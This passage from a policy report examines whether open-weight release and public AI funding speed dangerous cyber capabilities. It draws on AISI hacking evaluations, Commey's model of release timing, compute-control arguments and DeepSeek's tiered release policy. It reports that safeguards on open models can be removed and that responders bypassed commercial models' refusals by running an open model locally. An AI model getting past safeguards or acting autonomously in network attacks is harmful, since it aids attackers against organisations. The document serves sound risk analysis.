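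Comparing Phase II projects with the rest would be misleading, because the department chose them partly for their earlier success. Those projects would probably do better even if the extra money had no effect.

Canada could also track rejected applicants to check whether a C$1 subsidy raises a firm's computing budget by C$1 or mostly replaces money the firm would have spent. Britain could choose among suitable applicants by lottery if they request more GPU-hours than it has.

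None of the three countries appears to have published a plan for such a study. IFP urges the Energy Department to set measurable goals, and the nuclear challenge already aims to halve project schedules and cut operating costs by more than half. But meeting those targets wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from Genesis. In July the White House told science agencies to examine which funding programmes have the greatest impact, so the department has a reason to find out. It already has the applications, and following up a few hundred rejected teams would cost very little compared with $434 million.

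## Whether open release and public funding speed dangerous capabilities

A model that can find flaws in software can help people fix or exploit them. Governments that fund AI research or open models may therefore speed up dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Cyberattacks are the best case to examine, because testers can measure how far a model gets in an attack, and some open-weight models from 2026 can carry out much of one on their own.

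### How far open-weight models trail in cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, AISI concluded that two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

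The main evidence comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a code. Eighteen of the tasks were suited to people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

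AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI puts less weight on these simulations because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

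Open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

AISI warns that its results don't apply to other abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. They also don't predict whether open models will soon match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that marked a jump in hacking ability in April 2026. A later test supports this caution. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model of July 2026, reached step 17 of the same attack on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.2 reached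 step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20. When the frontier has just jumped, an open model can therefore be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable.

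Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Real networks are often harder targets than the test network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Permanent release and access for defenders

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban customers and repair weak safeguards. It loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights. People who run an open model themselves can also get round the safeguards built into it, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Users can even weaken these safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, according to Özcan and colleagues.

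In October 2026, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But most of the criminal use that investigators have documented involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), by the London defence think tank RUSI. This may partly be because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic could find and report users whose work might have supported biological weapons because they were using its servers, but nobody has server records for a model running on a criminal's own computer.

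The main argument for release is that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in July 2026 when they urged policymakers not to ban open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some signatories profit when customers run open models on their chips or cloud services. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

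Their best example is an attack on Hugging Face that month by AI agents that OpenAI had been testing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. This shows that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but not that public release is the only solution. Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer restrictions, or that responders could keep a vetted private model.

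In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues instead that when everyone can see a model's vulnerabilities, people can also fix them. That has worked well for open-source software, but a corrected model doesn't replace the copies people already have, so an attacker can keep using the old one.

Supporters of release also argue that withholding a model achieves little because someone else will publish one like it. This argument was more convincing before autumn 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has since kept the weights of its latest flagship model private, while Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of theirs. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Other developers' release decisions depend partly on rules and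 on what their competitors do, so governments should not treat them as fixed.

Many small increases in danger can also add up to a large one when developers judge each new model against those already available. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for malicious uses in 2025 and released it after finding that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this standard a moving target. If every developer follows it, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

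### Whom withholding delays

Commey built a model to compare these arguments. In the model, a laboratory has already trained an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds the system, sophisticated attackers may steal the weights or find a foreign equivalent. Defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software, may also find a substitute, but not necessarily as quickly. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

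Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting a substitute at any time. If its average wait is 1/λ years, the probability that it is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Public release ends the wait for everyone, so it adds most to the groups that would otherwise have waited longest:

capability added by release = usefulness × e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so if a system is withheld, they wait an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still not have one. If the system is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds 0.39 units of capability to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders, so withholding it would hold back the defenders more. But if attackers wait five years on average and defenders only eight months, release adds 0.82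 units to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders.

A larger gain for defenders isn't enough to justify release. Opportunistic attackers might never have found a substitute, so they gain nearly a full unit. The result then depends on how many of them there are and how much damage they do. To allow for this, Commey adds up the benefits and harms of four policies over time, with an extra cost for publishing weights that nobody can recall:

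| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of 2,048 scenarios in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the system first, then everyone | −1.07 | 31% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Access only through the provider | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The shares depend on the range of values Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Access through the provider ranks first in only 8% of scenarios with narrower ranges but 32% with wider ones. The baseline values are also illustrative. AISI's figure of four to seven months can't replace them, because a gap between release dates doesn't show how long a particular group takes to get a model and use it.

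The model also leaves out events that would help both sides at once, such as a public leak. It treats access as all or nothing, and the user has to supply the expected harm from a catastrophe. Its biggest limitation for studying the pace of AI is that it starts with a finished system, so it can't show whether publishing that system would help competitors build a more dangerous one.

### Public money and the time left for safety work

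Some people object to any new public money for AI capabilities because it leaves less time to learn how to control them. One ordinary advance takes away little of that time, at most about two weeks for a method that makes training 10% more efficient. An advance on the scale of the transformer would take away far more, and a funder can't predict which grant will produce one. The average effect of grants could therefore be larger than the effect of a typical grant.

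Public money for open models raises a different concern, because attackers who can't train their own models depend on the best open models, not the best closed ones. Apertus and OLMo are well behind the leading Chinese open models in general ability, so they probably give attackers little they couldn't already download. A government that paid for the world's best open-weight model would help attackers much more, even if that model was months behind the best closed models.

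A public programme can also speed up AI by alarming a rival country. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, helped DARPA win funding for Strategic Computing, and that reaction arguably did more for American AI than Japan's results did. A few university grants are unlikely to alarm a rival now, when companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A national project to build the most powerful AI might, because other governments could see it as a bid for military advantage.

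### Paying for protection first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. A research agency can speed up protective technologies without stopping anyone's work. For example, it could pay people to repair widely used software before it funds more capable models.

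Commey's model gives an idea of what such spending could achieve. Suppose selected defenders get a system T years before its public release. They gain a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the release:

chance of a head start = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Here 1/μ is the average time defenders need, and 1/λ is the attackers' average wait. If defenders need about five months on average (μ = 2.5), attackers wait six months on average (λ = 2), and the public release comes after six months, defenders have a 50% chance of finishing first. Doubling the delay to a year raises the chance only to 55%, because many attackers will have found a substitute by then. Helping defenders work twice as fast, with the delay still at six months, raises it to 69%. Funding repairs can therefore help more than a longer delay.

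The United States has started something of this kind with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026. It checks flaws that people have found with AI and passes them to those who can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures for how quickly the repairs happen, which a funder would most need to know.

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of safety research. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into successful products. Security tests pose a similar problem, because developers can use a test's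 automatic scoring of attacks as a reward when training models.

Choosing projects by topic would prevent only some of this. The grants behind FlashAttention were apparently for other subjects, so an agency trying to avoid capability research could easily have funded it. Funding software repair is safer, since a repaired program protects its users without making any AI model more capable. Studies of how models learn are much harder to classify.

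### Better algorithms and limits on compute

Governments that wanted to restrain AI would probably start with compute, because large data centres are easy to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes an agreement under which countries would ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. Better algorithms would weaken this agreement. A dangerous model might need less compute than the limit allows, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually the model might need so few chips that a developer could train it outside the monitored data centres.

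How long this would take depends on the rate of progress. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁷ FLOP today. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 10²³ operations in a year, so the requirement would have to fall 10,000-fold before such a small machine could train the model in that time:

years needed = ln 10,000 ÷ ln (yearly gain in efficiency)

This takes a little over eight years at 3x a year, the lower of the two estimates Barnett cites, and just over two years at 60x, the higher. The higher estimate measures catch-up progress, so it may exaggerate what someone could do from scratch. Gundlach and colleagues' work is also somewhat reassuring, because if the most important improvements mainly help large training runs, small hidden runs will benefit less from them.

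Releasing a dangerous model would weaken the controls much faster. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. Most individuals couldn't get that many, but a well-funded criminal group could easily rent them. After such a release, inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large training sites.

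Barnett found in earlier work that compute caps would have ruled out only about half of past innovations, and therefore wants any such agreement to also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities and research on training one model across many sites. Governments now fund both, and Project Tapestry exists to train models across sites. Funding this research conflicts with keeping the option of compute controls. But private laboratories also improve algorithms, so ending the grants would only delay the problem. Barnett also recommends public funding for research on chip monitoring, which would strengthen controls and has little obvious use in building better models.

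### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that the industry should pace the development of frontier AI. He made a similar call in December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report from 观察者网. The report describes his proposal as a speed limit that would restrict AI's role in its own development and control how quickly each generation follows the last. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

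That delay of about two months is more than four times the two weeks that a 10% gain in efficiency would save, although a late start may not delay the release by as much. Decisions inside a few companies can therefore easily have a larger effect than ordinary research grants. A general slowdown might suit Anthropic because it would help preserve the company's lead, but postponing its own model hurts the company if competitors continue.

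A pause by the leaders would also give others time to catch up. If open-weight developers kept their pace, a two-month pause would remove 30% to 50% of their four-to-seven-month lag in cyber abilities. But they might slow down too, because they learn a great deal from the leaders' models.

Governments have mostly favored open release. In July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to computing.

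Both governments have nevertheless restricted AI, or proposed to, when they saw a threat to national security. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. Restrictions like this keep a capability from foreigners but don't slow its development, and a rival may respond by building its own sooner.

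### Staged and conditional release

Governments and developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In 2024, the US agency NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being because the evidence was too weak. It wanted the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act, according to The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now*. Özcan and colleagues would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before they publish its weights.

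DeepSeek has come close to adopting this idea. In December 2026 it published a three-tier policy that it applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek can release a model after routine tests if it is below the best open-weight model in an area. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model needs further analysis and approval, and Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek may publish such models in stages. If a model matches the overall frontier, DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin. Kimi K3 would have fallen into the middle tier for cyberattacks in July 2026, since it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the best closed models.

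DeepSeek would test models without the protections of its online service, which is the right test for weights that anyone can run. But the lowest tier has the same flaw as OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss, because a competitor's release can move a model into that tier without making the model safer. A committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own teams would judge its compliance. The policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the day after publication, according to 观察者网, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek still stands by it.

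Giving defenders early access works only if they have time to use it. In 2019, OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to release its largest version, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. With Commey's baseline values, giving defenders access 264 days early would give them a 66% chance of a head start, compared with 7% for 11 days. These figures apply only if nobody leaks the model. The White House had hoped that limiting access to Anthropic's models would give American defenders time to repair their software, but it changed its approach partly because unauthorised people had gained access, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

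Commey recommends releasing a model once certain results are achieved, such as tested repairs to important software, rather than on a set date. A government that pays for an open model could make this a condition of the grant. It could also require outside tests and limit how dangerous the model may be, regardless of what competitors have published. These terms would probably not delay a model like Apertus or OLMo, but they would matter for a publicly funded laboratory at the frontier. The laboratory's members would find them easier to agree on before it had a valuable model to release.
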